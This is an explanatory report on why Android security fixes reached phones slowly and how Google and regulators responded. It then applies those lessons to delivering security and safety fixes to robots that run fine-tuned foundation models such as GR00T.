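| Walton | 0.00 | 0.09 | 6.00 | 0.27 |

The weights in the formula are a judgement, but weighting f, u and m equally hardly changed the manufacturers' ranking. Asus shows why the score needs all three parts. Half of its phones ran its newest version, yet the phones it sold had an average of six known, unfixed flaws each.

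Android as a whole scored 2.87, and about 2.2 of those points came from the term for m. A manufacturer earns those points by fixing a flaw on at least one of its phones, even if its other models never get the fix. On this measure, Nexus phones were no better than all other Android phones combined, which had an m of 0.53. But 39% of Nexus phones were free of known flaws, compared with 10% of the others. Fixes existed for both groups, but a much smaller share of the other phones received them.

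Thomas and colleagues then looked for where updates were delayed. Once a new version had appeared on one phone of a given model, it reached half of the phones of that model within 30 days and 95% within 324 days. Across Android, a new version took 350 days to reach half of all devices and 1,100 days to reach 95%. If users had been the main obstacle, updates would also have spread slowly among phones of the same model. The researchers concluded that the main bottleneck was the manufacturers, who often prepared no update.

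This test is better evidence against blaming users for the delays than against blaming network operators. If a manufacturer sold a model through only one operator, the update would spread just as quickly once the operator released it, however long the operator had held it back. The researchers could not separate an operator's own delays from the mix of phones on its network. They estimated that doing so would take data from 100,000 devices a day for at least a year.

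In his thesis, Thomas extended the data to March 2016. LG's score rose to 4.28 and the Nexus phones' score to 5.63, but the average for Android fell to 2.71.

### What buyers could not see

Thomas and colleagues explain the manufacturers' inaction as a "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. A manufacturer knows whether a phone is secure and whether it will get updates, but a buyer can't tell and so has no reason to pay more for better support. A manufacturer that spends money on updates therefore can't recover it through a higher price, and has to compete with others that save the expense. Thomas calls this lack of economic incentive the root cause of slow updates. He proposed the FUM score partly as a remedy, since buyers and regulators could use it to compare manufacturers.

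The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found evidence that buyers lacked information about security updates. In 2016 it ordered eight device manufacturers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they issued these updates, and it published its report in February 2018. Support periods varied widely, even among phones that cost the same or came from the same company. Some phones got updates for many years, while others got none. A post on the FTC's business blog suggested that it was hard to compare phones' security support before buying.

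The FTC's findings also complicate the lemons argument, which assumes that sellers know what they are selling. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor, many manufacturers kept no regular records of their updates, and some told the FTC they could not commit to a support period because they could not predict the market. A buyer who asked how long a phone would get updates might have found that the manufacturer had not decided. Orrick's *FTC's Report on Mobile-Device-Security-Update Practices* (2018) describes decisions about support as ad hoc. They depended on the phone's age, popularity and price, the cost of support and the seriousness of the flaw, and the same phone could follow different update schedules with different carriers.

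The Commission recommended that manufacturers state a minimum support period, keep better records and separate security fixes from larger software updates, but it set no legal minimum for the support period.

Buyers did have one sign of a phone's security, the "security patch level" in the settings menu, a date that shows which of Google's monthly fixes the phone should contain. The German company Security Research Labs tested whether phones contained the fixes that this date implied (Lell and Nohl, 2018, *Mind the Gap*). It compiled each affected piece of Google's code with and without the fix, using many different compilers and settings. It then removed the memory addresses that change from one build to the next, computed a digital fingerprint of what was left, and searched the phone's software for the fingerprints of the fixed and unfixed versions. The company had tests for 164 critical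 or serious fixes from 2017.

In April 2018 they reported that phones from Google, Sony and Samsung lacked on average no more than one of the fixes they should have had, while those from TCL and ZTE lacked more than four. The differences between chip makers were larger, with phones lacking fewer than 0.5 fixes on average if they had Samsung chips and 9.7 if they had MediaTek chips.

These first figures were too high. Schlabs (2018) corrected them that June in *The Android ecosystem contains a hidden patch gap*, explaining that the company had mixed amateur versions of Android with official ones and had assigned some fixes to the wrong Android versions or dates. It had also assumed that manufacturers would apply Google's fixes unchanged, but some had rewritten them, often for good reasons, and the tests recorded the rewritten fixes as missing. Even after the correction, Schlabs reported that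 some manufacturers regularly missed fixes. However, a missing fix does not always leave a phone open to attack, because the flaw may be impossible to exploit on that phone.

### Patch lag since 2015

Manufacturers became faster after these studies. *The Android patch ecosystem* (Schlabs and Lell, 2020) examined about 17,000 official Android versions from major manufacturers. Manufacturers built 90% of the 2018 versions within 44 days of the patch level date, and 90% of the 2019 versions within 38 days. The average number of missing fixes per version fell from 0.7 to below 0.3. These figures cover only updates that manufacturers built, so they don't get worse when a manufacturer stops updating a phone.

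Measuring the delay from Google's monthly bulletin understates it, because a fix can already be old when Google lists it. In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019) compared the dates of Google's bulletins from August 2015 to January 2019 with the dates on which Linux and Qualcomm had fixed their own code. On average, Google listed a fix 324.9 days after Linux had made it and 307.8 days after Qualcomm had.

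In the most recent measurement, *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked the fixes for 17 serious Linux flaws. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's monthly kernel branches, the versions of the kernel that Google prepares for phones. That median counts only branches that had received the fix, and including those still without it raises the median to at least 71.4 days. The first repaired software for Google's own Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones came a median of 181 days after the Linux fix.

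| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Patch lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Linux release | First Android version containing it | 137 days (average) |
| Farhang and colleagues | Linux fix | Google's bulletin | 324.9 days (average) |
| Schlabs and Lell | Patch level date | Manufacturer's build | 38 days (90% of builds in 2019) |
| Shehada and Qian | Linux fix | Google's kernel branches | 21.5 days (median) |
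| Shehada and Qian | Linux fix | Software for Pixel phones | 181 days (median) |

The rows don't form a trend, because each study measured a different part of the route. The 181-day figure also comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone, all from one manufacturer. Still, 64.1% of the Pixel software versions that Shehada and Qian checked contained at least one of the 17 flaws after it was public. The 2015 figure of 87.7% describes a period when many phones received hardly any updates. Today a phone can get monthly updates and still lack a fix that Linux developers published half a year earlier.

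### Whether fragmentation caused the lag

There is good evidence that fragmentation makes updates slower and more expensive. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC attributed slow updates largely to manufacturers' changes to the operating system for individual devices. A single update could need dozens or hundreds of separate modifications and rounds of testing. Manufacturers that made their own operating system tended to promise longer support because they had fewer altered versions to maintain. Much of this evidence came from manufacturers, who had a reason to blame complexity, but Schlabs and Lell found the same pattern in the software. The fastest manufacturers, such as Nokia and Google, sold few models and changed Android very little, and manufacturers generally took longer to update Android versions that few of their phones used.

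Patch lag also causes some fragmentation. A phone that gets no updates stays on its old version while newer phones are updated, which adds to the number of versions in use. It is therefore hard to tell from counts of versions and delays which caused the other.

Some phones were slow to get fixes even without much fragmentation. The Symphony W68 scored worst in the Cambridge data, yet every one the researchers saw ran the same version of Android. Pixel phones are an even clearer case, since Google makes both the phones and the operating system. Their delay may have more to do with recognising which fixes matter than with fragmentation. Only three of the 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian followed appeared in Google's security bulletins during the study, so anyone who relied on the bulletins would have missed the other 14.

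Short support periods explain why many phones never got a fix, but not why fixes came late to phones that were still supported. Farhang and colleagues found that Android 4.4 stopped receiving fixes 22 months before version 4.4.4 did, although the two were released only about eight months apart. Many flaws that Google fixed in newer versions probably remained in the older ones. In the Cambridge data, the HTC Desire HD A9191 received only one update, in early 2012.

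Chip makers can stop an update even when a phone manufacturer wants to provide one. If a chip maker no longer supplies drivers and firmware for an old chip, the manufacturer can't easily write its own. None of these studies measured how often that happened, but the delays depend on who wrote the code. *An Empirical Study of Android Security Bulletins in Different Vendors* (Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues, 2020) compared Google's bulletins with those of Samsung, LG and Huawei. Samsung listed fixes for Qualcomm's components an average of 1.75 months after Google did, and kernel fixes 1.3 months after. For Android's application framework, which Google writes, the delay was about a week. LG showed a similar pattern.

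Samsung had the same commercial incentives and much the same range of phones in every case compared, so weak incentives alone can't explain why it handled some code more slowly. However, the dates show when fixes were announced, and phones may have received them earlier or later. Huawei announced nearly all its fixes without delay, but its announcements covered only about half of the fixes listed in Google's bulletins.

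MediaTek's poor result in the Security Research Labs data also suggests that some fixes stopped at the chip makers, and Lell and Nohl thought chip makers had probably forgotten to pass some on. But MediaTek's chips are common in cheap phones, whose manufacturers may spend less on updates.

Weak incentives fit the widest range of facts, including the ad hoc decisions that the FTC found and the phones that never received an update. They also fit the improvement after 2015, which followed public criticism and published comparisons, but this isn't proof because other things changed at the same time. Google and Samsung had promised monthly updates shortly before the Cambridge study appeared, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, and Google later changed Android's design and certification to make updates easier.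 The lemons argument also doesn't explain why LG scored nearly 15 times as high as Walton, because it predicts little effort from every manufacturer.

Fragmentation and weak incentives probably worked together to keep fixes from reaching phones. A manufacturer has to merge and test each fix for every version of Android it has altered, which costs about the same whether it has sold ten thousand phones or ten million. A small manufacturer such as Walton has to recover that cost from far fewer customers. Robot makers are in a similar position, since even a successful robot sells far fewer units than a popular phone.

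## How Google used certification and redesign to speed up fixes

Google doesn't own most of the companies that sell Android phones and can't order them to fix a flaw, but it has influenced them in two ways. First, it withholds its app store and other services from manufacturers that don't meet its conditions. This addresses weak incentives, because a company that neglects its phones could lose services it needs. Second, Google has restructured Android so that a fix needs less work from the manufacturer, or none at all. This addresses fragmentation by making each altered version easier to update.

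### What manufacturers signed to get Google's apps

Android's open code covers the basic features of an operating system but not Google's own apps, such as the Play Store. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) describes how Google required manufacturers to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement before they could license those apps. Under this agreement, manufacturers had to follow Google's minimum technical standard, the Compatibility Definition Document, on every device they sold with any version of Android, and test those devices for compatibility. The app licence also required them to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser.

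The tests are a software package, the Compatibility Test Suite, which checks that the functions Android offers to apps behave as the document requires. A full run can take more than three days on a single phone, according to *TREBLE*, a 2019 paper by Yim, Malchev and other Google engineers.

A manufacturer without the licence lost both the Play Store and Google's proprietary programming interfaces, which are ready-made functions that apps call on. The EU judges found that apps would malfunction without these interfaces and that fixing the malfunctions would be expensive. The gap between the interfaces and the open code widened over the years, so the licence became harder to do without.

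These tests mainly check compatibility. A phone can pass with an unfixed driver flaw, because such a flaw usually doesn't stop apps from working. To find out whether a phone has the latest fixes, people have to rely on its security patch level, a date the manufacturer sets itself.

The patch date can also mean two things, because each of Google's monthly bulletins has a partial and a complete patch level (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024, *50 Shades of Support*). The partial level covers flaws in Android's own system components. The complete level, dated four days later, also covers product-specific flaws and flaws in closed-source parts such as Qualcomm's chips. Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the partial level and Google the complete one. Two phones with almost the same date may therefore differ in whether they have the chip maker's fixes.

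### The update terms of 2018

In 2018 Google made security updates a condition of access. The news site The Verge obtained one of the new contracts, and Engadget's *Popular Android devices must receive two years of security updates* (2018) summarises its terms. They applied to any model that more than 100,000 people had activated:

- The manufacturer had to provide security updates for at least two years, with at least four in the first year.
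- At the end of each month, the phone had to have protection against every flaw identified more than 90 days earlier.
- The terms covered 75% of a manufacturer's qualifying models from 31 July 2018 and all of them from 31 January 2019.
- If a manufacturer broke the terms, Google could refuse to approve a device, which would effectively block its sale.

The 90-day rule gave manufacturers up to about four months to fix a flaw. A flaw identified on 10 January would be only 80 days old at the end of March, so the manufacturer had until the end of April to fix it. The rule also did not shorten the long delay before Linux and Qualcomm fixes appeared in Google's bulletins.

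The threshold of 100,000 activations exempted less popular phones. Android Authority's *Google's contract with OEMs now says 2 years of Android updates mandatory* (2018) points out that a small company such as Essential could stop updating without penalty, although Essential had a good record. The exemption spared small manufacturers a cost they would struggle to recover, but the terms therefore did the least for the phones that were already least likely to get updates. A threshold of that size would probably exempt most robots.

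Officially the contract covered only the European Economic Area, though Android Authority expected similar or stricter rules elsewhere. When the terms became public, TechTarget's *Google sets Android security updates rules but enforcement is unclear* questioned whether Google would punish manufacturers that broke them. Google had the means to enforce them, since the European Commission had found that it actively monitored and enforced its anti-fragmentation agreements. But those agreements protected Google from rival versions of Android, and it had less to gain from blocking a popular phone over a late fix.

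Google also tried rewarding manufacturers through its Android Enterprise Recommended programme, which lists devices it considers suitable for businesses. According to Microsoft, a listed device originally had to get fixes within 90 days for at least three years. Google later loosened this requirement for ordinary office phones. The Android 12 rules require their makers to publish the date when updates will end, but set no minimum period and no deadline for each fix. Only rugged devices, built for places such as warehouses, kept the 90-day rule.

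### Separating Android from the hardware code

A contract can make a manufacturer want to send an update, but the manufacturer may still need new drivers from the chip maker. Yim and colleagues rated how much each group wants to update phones already sold. They rated Google high and manufacturers, carriers and users medium. They rated chip makers low, because chip makers care more about launching new products. These ratings are Google's judgement, not measurements, but they explain why Project Treble aimed to let other companies update Android without waiting for the chip maker.

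Before Treble, parts of Android loaded the chip maker's code into their own memory and shared software libraries with it. A new version of Android could therefore require changes to the hardware code as well. Treble, which Google first released with Android 8.0 in 2017, separated the two:

1. Google put the code that works on any phone into one package, the system image, and the code for particular chips and devices, including drivers, into another, the vendor image.
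2. It turned most of the hardware code into separate programs. Android now sends them requests, for instance to take a photograph, in a fixed format with a version number.
3. It added a second set of tests, the Vendor Test Suite, to check that the hardware code handles those requests correctly. The manufacturer also has to run compatibility tests with Google's unmodified Android on the phone, which shows that the hardware code works without the manufacturer's changes to Android.
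4. When a new version of Android comes out, the manufacturer can replace the system image and keep the old vendor image.

In early 2017 Google's engineers installed the same copy of Android on three phone models with three different chips. All three started properly and met Google's compliance requirements. The redesign took two years and involved more than 30 development teams. It also made phones slightly less efficient. They used about 4% more battery charge when recording high-definition video.

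Manufacturers using Treble still had to merge each new version with their own changes, test the result and send it out. Treble also did little to address flaws in the hardware code. An upgrade can leave that code untouched, so a phone may run a new version of Android on old drivers with known flaws. Compatibility with old hardware code also lasts only about four years, covering the current version and the previous three, according to Malchev, Dsouza and Bhora (2020) in *Treble Plus One Equals Four*.

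The redesign also created extra work for chip makers, who had the least interest in doing it. Google had promised manufacturers that new hardware requirements would apply only to new phones, so they could upgrade an old phone without changing its drivers. But manufacturers often put the same chip in old and new phones, so within three years of a chip's launch, its maker could have to support up to six combinations of Android version and hardware code. Malchev and colleagues say this work limited how long chip makers offered support.

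In December 2020, Google and Qualcomm announced a remedy. From Android 11 onwards, Google would stop imposing new requirements on existing chips as well as on existing phones. In return, Qualcomm would support each new chip for four Android versions and four years of security updates. Google therefore needed an agreement with Qualcomm, the largest obstacle on the other side of the technical boundary, in addition to the boundary itself.

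### Updates that bypass the manufacturer

Google could update some of its software without waiting for manufacturers. *All About Updates* (Malchev, 2019) explains that Google had for years used the Play Store to update Google Mobile Services, which includes Play services, the background software that many apps rely on. Google updated WebView, which displays web pages inside apps, the same way.

Project Mainline extended this method to parts of the operating system on phones that launched with Android 10 or later. *Fresher OS with Projects Treble and Mainline* (Ghuloum and Ben Ari, 2019) describes a new type of file that loads much earlier than an app when the phone starts, which lets Google replace components that an ordinary app update can't reach. The first replaceable components included the software that decodes audio and video, a security library and the component that looks up internet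 addresses. Media components had accounted for nearly 40% of recently patched flaws. The number of replaceable components had grown to 25 by the time of Acar and colleagues' study.

After both projects, responsibility for getting a fix to a licensed phone looked like this:

| Part of the phone | Who prepares the fix | Who sends it to the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Google's apps, Play services and WebView | Google | Google |
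| Mainline components | Google, with contributions from manufacturers | Google |
| The rest of Android | Google, then the manufacturer | Manufacturer or network operator |
| Drivers and chip firmware | Chip maker, then the manufacturer | Manufacturer or network operator |
| The manufacturer's own additions | Manufacturer | Manufacturer or network operator |

Direct updates also carry a risk, because one faulty update can reach phones from many manufacturers at once. Google added failsafe mechanisms to Mainline and tested components with manufacturers before release. Yim warns more generally that fast updates can spread new vulnerabilities if nobody rigorously reviews and tests the original code.

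### How much faster updates became

According to Google's figures, new versions of Android spread much faster after Treble. Malchev compared two versions about a year after each came out. Android 8.0 had reached 8.9% of devices by late July 2018, and Android 9 had reached 22.6% by late August 2019. Phones that upgraded to 8.0 didn't have Treble, but many that upgraded to Android 9 did.

Adoption sped up again with the next version, Android 10. It reached 100 million devices in five months, 28% faster than its predecessor, according to Android Police's *Android 10 has been the most quickly adopted Android update ever* (2020). When Android 11 came out, Android 10 had 667 million active users, 82% of whom had received it as an update rather than preinstalled on a phone.

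Treble may not be the only reason upgrades got faster. Google was also working directly with chip makers, and Malchev says this alone cut the average upgrade time by more than three months. More importantly, these figures cover upgrades to new versions of Android, not security fixes. A phone can get every monthly fix without upgrading.

Ghuloum and Ben Ari give one figure for security, which is that 84% more devices received security updates in the last quarter of 2018 than a year earlier. By then, phones with Treble had been on sale for more than a year, and the first deadline in the new contract had passed. Either could have caused the increase, and some of it may reflect more phones in use.

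*Data Security on Mobile Devices* (Zinkus, Jois and Green, 2021) still described the rate at which updates reached Android phones as "deeply lagging". Acar and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, later collected 367,000 official update records for 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. They found that the delay in updates depended heavily on how often the manufacturer chose to update a model. The delay was about 24 days for phones on a monthly schedule, 41 for quarterly and 63 for twice-yearly. For some officially supported phones, it reached 300 days.

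A 300-day delay would far exceed the limit in the 2018 contract, but the contract required only two years of updates, and some of these phones may have been older than that. Android also remained fragmented. Acar and colleagues estimate that Samsung has to create and test about 20,000 variations of each security update to cover all its models, countries and carriers.

Popular phones did better. In January 2024, Microsoft examined the 100 Android models that businesses most commonly managed with its Intune software. An update with a patch level no more than a month old was available for 61 models, and one no more than three months old was available for 81. Five models had no update from the previous nine months. Three of these had already received the four years of updates their manufacturers promised. Updates for the other two had stopped after 31 and 33 months, and Microsoft could find no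 promise for either. Both had still received updates for longer than the two years in Google's contract.

Models on Google's recommended list had the best results, even though Google had dropped the 90-day rule for most of them. The 50 most common office phones on the list all had an update no more than two months old. This doesn't show that the programme made manufacturers faster, because those that applied may already have been the most careful. Six of 296 listed models had no recent updates, even though their entries said they were still supported.

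Patch levels can also make a phone look less protected than it is. Google's direct updates don't change the patch level, so a phone with an old one may still have the latest fix for a media component. These updates don't fix drivers.

### Phones without Google's licence

A manufacturer can avoid Google's conditions by using only the open code, as Amazon did with Fire OS. Its devices benefit from Treble, which is part of that code, but Google can't send them Mainline updates because they have no Play Store. The manufacturer can copy each published fix into its own version, but it has to build and distribute the update itself, and the 2018 terms don't require it to. Microsoft counted only devices that Google had certified, so its fairly good results don't cover devices without certification.

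Google's contracts also made such devices harder to sell. A manufacturer that wanted Google's apps on one phone could not sell any other phone with an incompatible version of Android, even one without Google apps. Six of the largest manufacturers refused to make Fire OS devices and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google.

In July 2018 the European Commission decided that this was an abuse of Google's dominant position. It also objected to Google's rules on preinstalling Search and Chrome and its payments for leaving out rival search services, and it fined Google €4.34 billion. The Commission didn't dispute Google's right to demand compatibility on phones with Google's apps, but it objected to the restriction on phones without them.

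Google's defence was that the agreements protected Android from fragmentation, meaning a proliferation of versions that could not run the same apps. The General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, rejected its arguments in 2022:

| Google's argument | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Android devices need to be compatible with each other. | The Commission had accepted compatibility rules for phones with Google's apps, so this did not justify restrictions on other phones. |
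| Fragmentation could threaten Android's survival. | That risk alone could not justify depriving incompatible versions of every market, and Google had not disproved the findings about Android's superior market power. |
| Poor versions would damage Google's reputation. | Google had not shown that it would be ineffective to stop their makers from using the names "Google" and "Android", which would restrict competition less. |
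| Other companies would profit from Google's technology. | This followed from Google's own choice to publish the code. |

The judges also relied on Google's internal documents, which showed that it designed the agreements partly to keep unapproved versions of Android off the market. The court upheld this part of the decision but annulled the finding on payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

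Google argued on appeal that the General Court should have asked whether Android would have grown as fast without the agreements, and that as Android's "steward" it had a legitimate interest in every device that used the code. HMD, which makes Nokia phones, supported Google. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal and confirmed the fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The court held the arguments about fragmentation inadmissible because they concerned facts, and an appeal can raise only points of law.

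The General Court thought it unnecessary to decide how harmful fragmentation was, and the Court of Justice could not reopen the question, so no EU court decided it. In a post about AI services on Android, Google still argues that consumers expect it and the manufacturers, as "stewards", to keep devices secure.

The ruling probably took away little of Google's power over security fixes. Under the 2018 update terms, manufacturers that failed to provide updates risked losing approval for phones with Google's apps, and the courts left Google free to set compatibility conditions for those phones. Banning Fire OS from a manufacturer's other products probably would not have brought fixes to its licensed phones any sooner. But a manufacturer can now sell a second range of phones that Google has no contractual means of keeping up to date.

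If a company came to dominate the market for robot models, the same reasoning would probably let it require tests of robots that use its services, but not let it forbid their makers from selling other robots with an unapproved version of the model. The company would also need something it could withhold from makers that refused the tests. Google could give away Android's code and still have leverage because manufacturers needed the Play Store. NVIDIA lets anyone download the weights of GR00T N1.7, so its leverage would have to come from something else robot makers want, such as later versions of the model or approval from its inspection lab.

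## How a fix could reach a robot whose model has been retrained

A robot foundation model runs inside ordinary software, and a robot maker can fix programming errors in that software with an update, much as a phone manufacturer would. A fault in the model's weights is harder to fix. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if a maker has fine-tuned the model, installing the supplier's corrected weights would erase the maker's changes.

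### Fixing the code around the model

In 2025 researchers found two serious security flaws in the software that NVIDIA publishes with GR00T. Either could have let an attacker take control of the computer running the model. NVIDIA learned of the first flaw on 22 May, according to *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports of such flaws to software companies. The programme published the advisory on 20 August. The next day NVIDIA received a report of another flaw in the same component, and the Zero Day Initiative published an advisory on it in December under the same title. The first fix may have left part of the problem in place, though neither advisory explains how the two flaws are related.

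NVIDIA released the fixes as commits, which are recorded changes to its published code. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Family Security Update Advisory* lists the August fix as commit 9ca97e1. In a November notice, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that every copy of GR00T N1.5 was vulnerable unless it included commit 7f53666. NVIDIA could not install either commit on anyone else's computer, so a robot maker had to hear about the flaw, merge the commit into its own copy of the code and send the result to its robots. The maker could use version-control software to check whether its copy included the commit.

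Makers also got conflicting advice about how urgent the second flaw was. *CVE-2025-33183* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, while the Zero Day Initiative rated it 9.8.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source platform, took longer to fix. Developers use it to train and run models from several suppliers, including GR00T. In December 2025, a researcher reported a critical flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-25874. The LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January and said the affected code needed an almost complete rewrite. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flaw was still unfixed in late April, when its details were already public, and the team planned a fix for version 0.6.0. Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said it had mostly been a research and prototyping tool, so the security of robots in use had not been a strong focus.

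Version 0.6.0 came out on 7 July 2026, about seven months after the first report. Its announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), doesn't mention the flaw. In mid-July, OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version. This is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0 but doesn't confirm it.

The new version also replaced GR00T N1.5 with N1.7, and Hugging Face told anyone who still needed N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1. A maker whose robots ran a retrained copy of N1.5 therefore had to keep the vulnerable software, write its own fix, or move to a new base model and repeat its fine-tuning, even though the vulnerability was a programming error that had nothing to do with the model's weights.

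### Why nobody can merge a fix into weights

A programmer can merge a code fix line by line because each line does something identifiable, but no single weight in a VLA means "stop when a person comes near". In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) tried to remove unwanted behaviour from OpenVLA by editing different parts of the model. The behaviour was spread across the whole model. OpenVLA still acted unsafely or against the rules in 12% of tests when they edited only the part that processes images, 8% when they edited only the language part, and 5% when they edited both and the layer that connects them.

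A fix can also have a different effect on a retrained copy. Suppose a toy model multiplies two weights, a and b, to decide how far an arm moves towards a person, with negative results moving it away. In the base model, a = 2 and b = 3, which gives 6. The supplier considers this too close and lowers b to 2, which reduces the result to 4. But a maker's fine-tuning has changed a to −1 in its copy. There, lowering b to 2 raises the result from −3 to −2, so the arm ends up closer to the person than it did before the fix. If the fine-tuning had set a to 0, the fix would have no effect.

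A real VLA combines billions of weights, so the maker has to run many trials to measure what a fix does to its own copy. If a robot fails in 1% of attempts, the chance that it gets through n attempts without failing is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. A maker therefore needs about 300 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for one hazard in one setting is below 1%.

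A fix needs to be tested on more than the hazard that prompted it, because an update can break things that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of open language models. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old versions had solved. One model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth before its update and the howler monkey afterward. Sheng and Lu tested signals that might predict which answers an update would break, such as the new model's confidence, and found none that worked for every task and update.

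Small updates are not necessarily safer. In *MUSCLE* (2024), which also studied language models, updates with smaller gains in average performance tended to break more of the answers the old model had got right, in some cases more than 60%. A robot maker should repeat its tests even when a supplier's release notes describe only "minor improvements".

### The available routes

There are six main ways to get a fix, or at least some protection, to a robot with a retrained model:

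| Route | Who can do it | What to test again | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a model on the supplier's servers | Model supplier | The robot's tasks and refusals with the new version | The update breaks something the maker had tested |
| Repeat the fine-tuning on a new base model | Robot maker | The whole robot, including speed of reaction | The old training data is missing, or fine-tuning weakens the fix |
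| Add the old fine-tuning difference to the new base model | Anyone with the three sets of weights | The same as after fresh fine-tuning | The two models don't match, and the robot loses skills |
| Change the guardrail or planner | Whoever runs it, usually the supplier or the maker | Refusals of both hazardous and harmless tasks | It misses hazards it has no information about |
| Tighten the controller's limits | Robot maker or integrator | Force, stopping distance, balance and task success | A slower robot can still do something dangerous |
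| Restrict or stop the robot | User, integrator or maker, and the supplier if it hosts the model | Stops from many points in the middle of a task | The robot drops its load or falls |

### Updating a model on the supplier's servers

Updating a planner such as ER 2 is the fastest route, because robots that use it get the new version with their next request. To test the new version before its robots use it, a robot maker needs advance notice and continued access to the old one.

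As a compromise, Sheng and Lu sent the old model the 10% of requests most likely to go wrong with the new one. The old model got some of these wrong that the new one would have got right, so overall accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three cases they describe, by 1.8 percentage points. This method would be a poor choice for a safety fix anyway, because it would still send some requests to the model with the known hazard.

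If the fault is in the VLA, such as in how it moves the arm towards people, a better planner can only avoid tasks that bring the arm near them.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

When NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7, it described the upgrade from N1.6 as a "drop-in swap". NVIDIA said users only had to point their software to the new model, and their existing robot configurations and workflows would carry over. The upgrade still required some editing because the options of the fine-tuning command had changed form, according to NVIDIA's guide for its simulator.

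The model itself changed much more. N1.7 has a new vision-language backbone, the part that interprets images and instructions. NVIDIA trained the model on 20,854 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, whereas N1.6 learned from a few thousand hours of robots under human control. A manufacturer can still use the configuration file that describes its robot's joints and cameras, but its fine-tuned weights and test results don't apply to the new model. NVIDIA's upgrade advice does not include repeating safety tests.

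After the swap, a maker with its own robot has to fine-tune N1.7 on its old demonstrations, compress the result if necessary, and test it on the robot. The computing is manageable, since NVIDIA's simulator guide uses 20,000 training steps on eight graphics processors. The demonstrations may be a bigger problem. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies may no longer have their old training data because of privacy rules or limited storage. A maker that deleted its recordings would have to guide the robot through the tasks again.

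If the new base model is safer because it learned to decline certain tasks, fine-tuning can also weaken that fix. The manufacturer would have to include examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data and test whether the model still declines those tasks.

Compressing a repaired model can also weaken the repair. Ranjan and Polyzou compressed their repaired models and tested them again. With their own method, the rate of unsafe or forbidden behaviour rose from 5% to 6% at 8 bits per weight and 8% at 4 bits. A cruder method, which trains the model away from the unwanted examples, also started at 5% but rose to 12% and 16%. A maker should therefore test the compressed version that its robots will run, because a weak repair could look as good as a strong one in the full version.

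### Adding the old fine-tuning to a new base

There may be a way to avoid repeating the training. If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, a maker can calculate new ones as follows:

θ_new = θ_base2 + (θ_tuned − θ_base1)

The part in brackets is the change that fine-tuning made to the old base model. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.58. If the same weight is 0.47 in the new base model, the maker adds the difference of 0.08 and gets 0.55. Doing this for every weight takes minutes and needs no training data.

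Rearranging the formula gives θ_tuned + (θ_base2 − θ_base1). A supplier could therefore publish only the difference between its two base models, and each maker could add the difference to its own copy without showing the supplier anything. This would be much like a software patch, except that it might ruin the model.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, measured when the addition works, using saved versions of the language model OLMo 2 from different points in its training. They fine-tuned each version on the same mathematics problems, added the difference to other versions and gave the results a school mathematics test. The final version scored as follows:

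| Final version of OLMo 2 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 65.5% |
| With its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |
| With the difference from a version saved shortly before it | 77.1% |
| With the difference from a much earlier version | 17.3% |

The shortcut did slightly better than fresh fine-tuning when the models were closely related, but when they were only distantly related, it left the model far worse than with no fine-tuning. Another round of fine-tuning raised its score to 78.7%, but this requires the data and training that the shortcut was supposed to save.

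Even between close versions, some skills transferred better than others. Lin and colleagues took the changes that fine-tuning had made to the language model Llama 3.0 and added them to the base version of Llama 3.1. The resulting model followed instructions slightly better than the official fine-tuned Llama 3.1, scoring 83.3% against 80.5%. But on harder mathematics problems it scored only 29.9%, while the official model scored 50.3%. A robot maker that checked only whether its robot still followed instructions could miss a similar loss in another skill.

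The two base models must also have the same architecture, because the formula needs a matching weight in each. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a mismatch in language models for phones, where the new base has fewer layers, different types of layer and a larger vocabulary. Many of the old differences then have no matching weight in the new base. A maker using GR00T would have to check that every layer of N1.7's new backbone has a counterpart of the same size in N1.6. If not, the maker could at most transfer the changes to other parts of the model, which would then receive input from a backbone they had never been used with.

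Models of the same size can still be incompatible. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change its output, so two models may store the same skill in different places. Adding the difference in weights by position would then change the wrong units. Rinaldi and colleagues therefore reorder one model's units to match the other's before adding the difference. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to transfer adapters between language models with different architectures.

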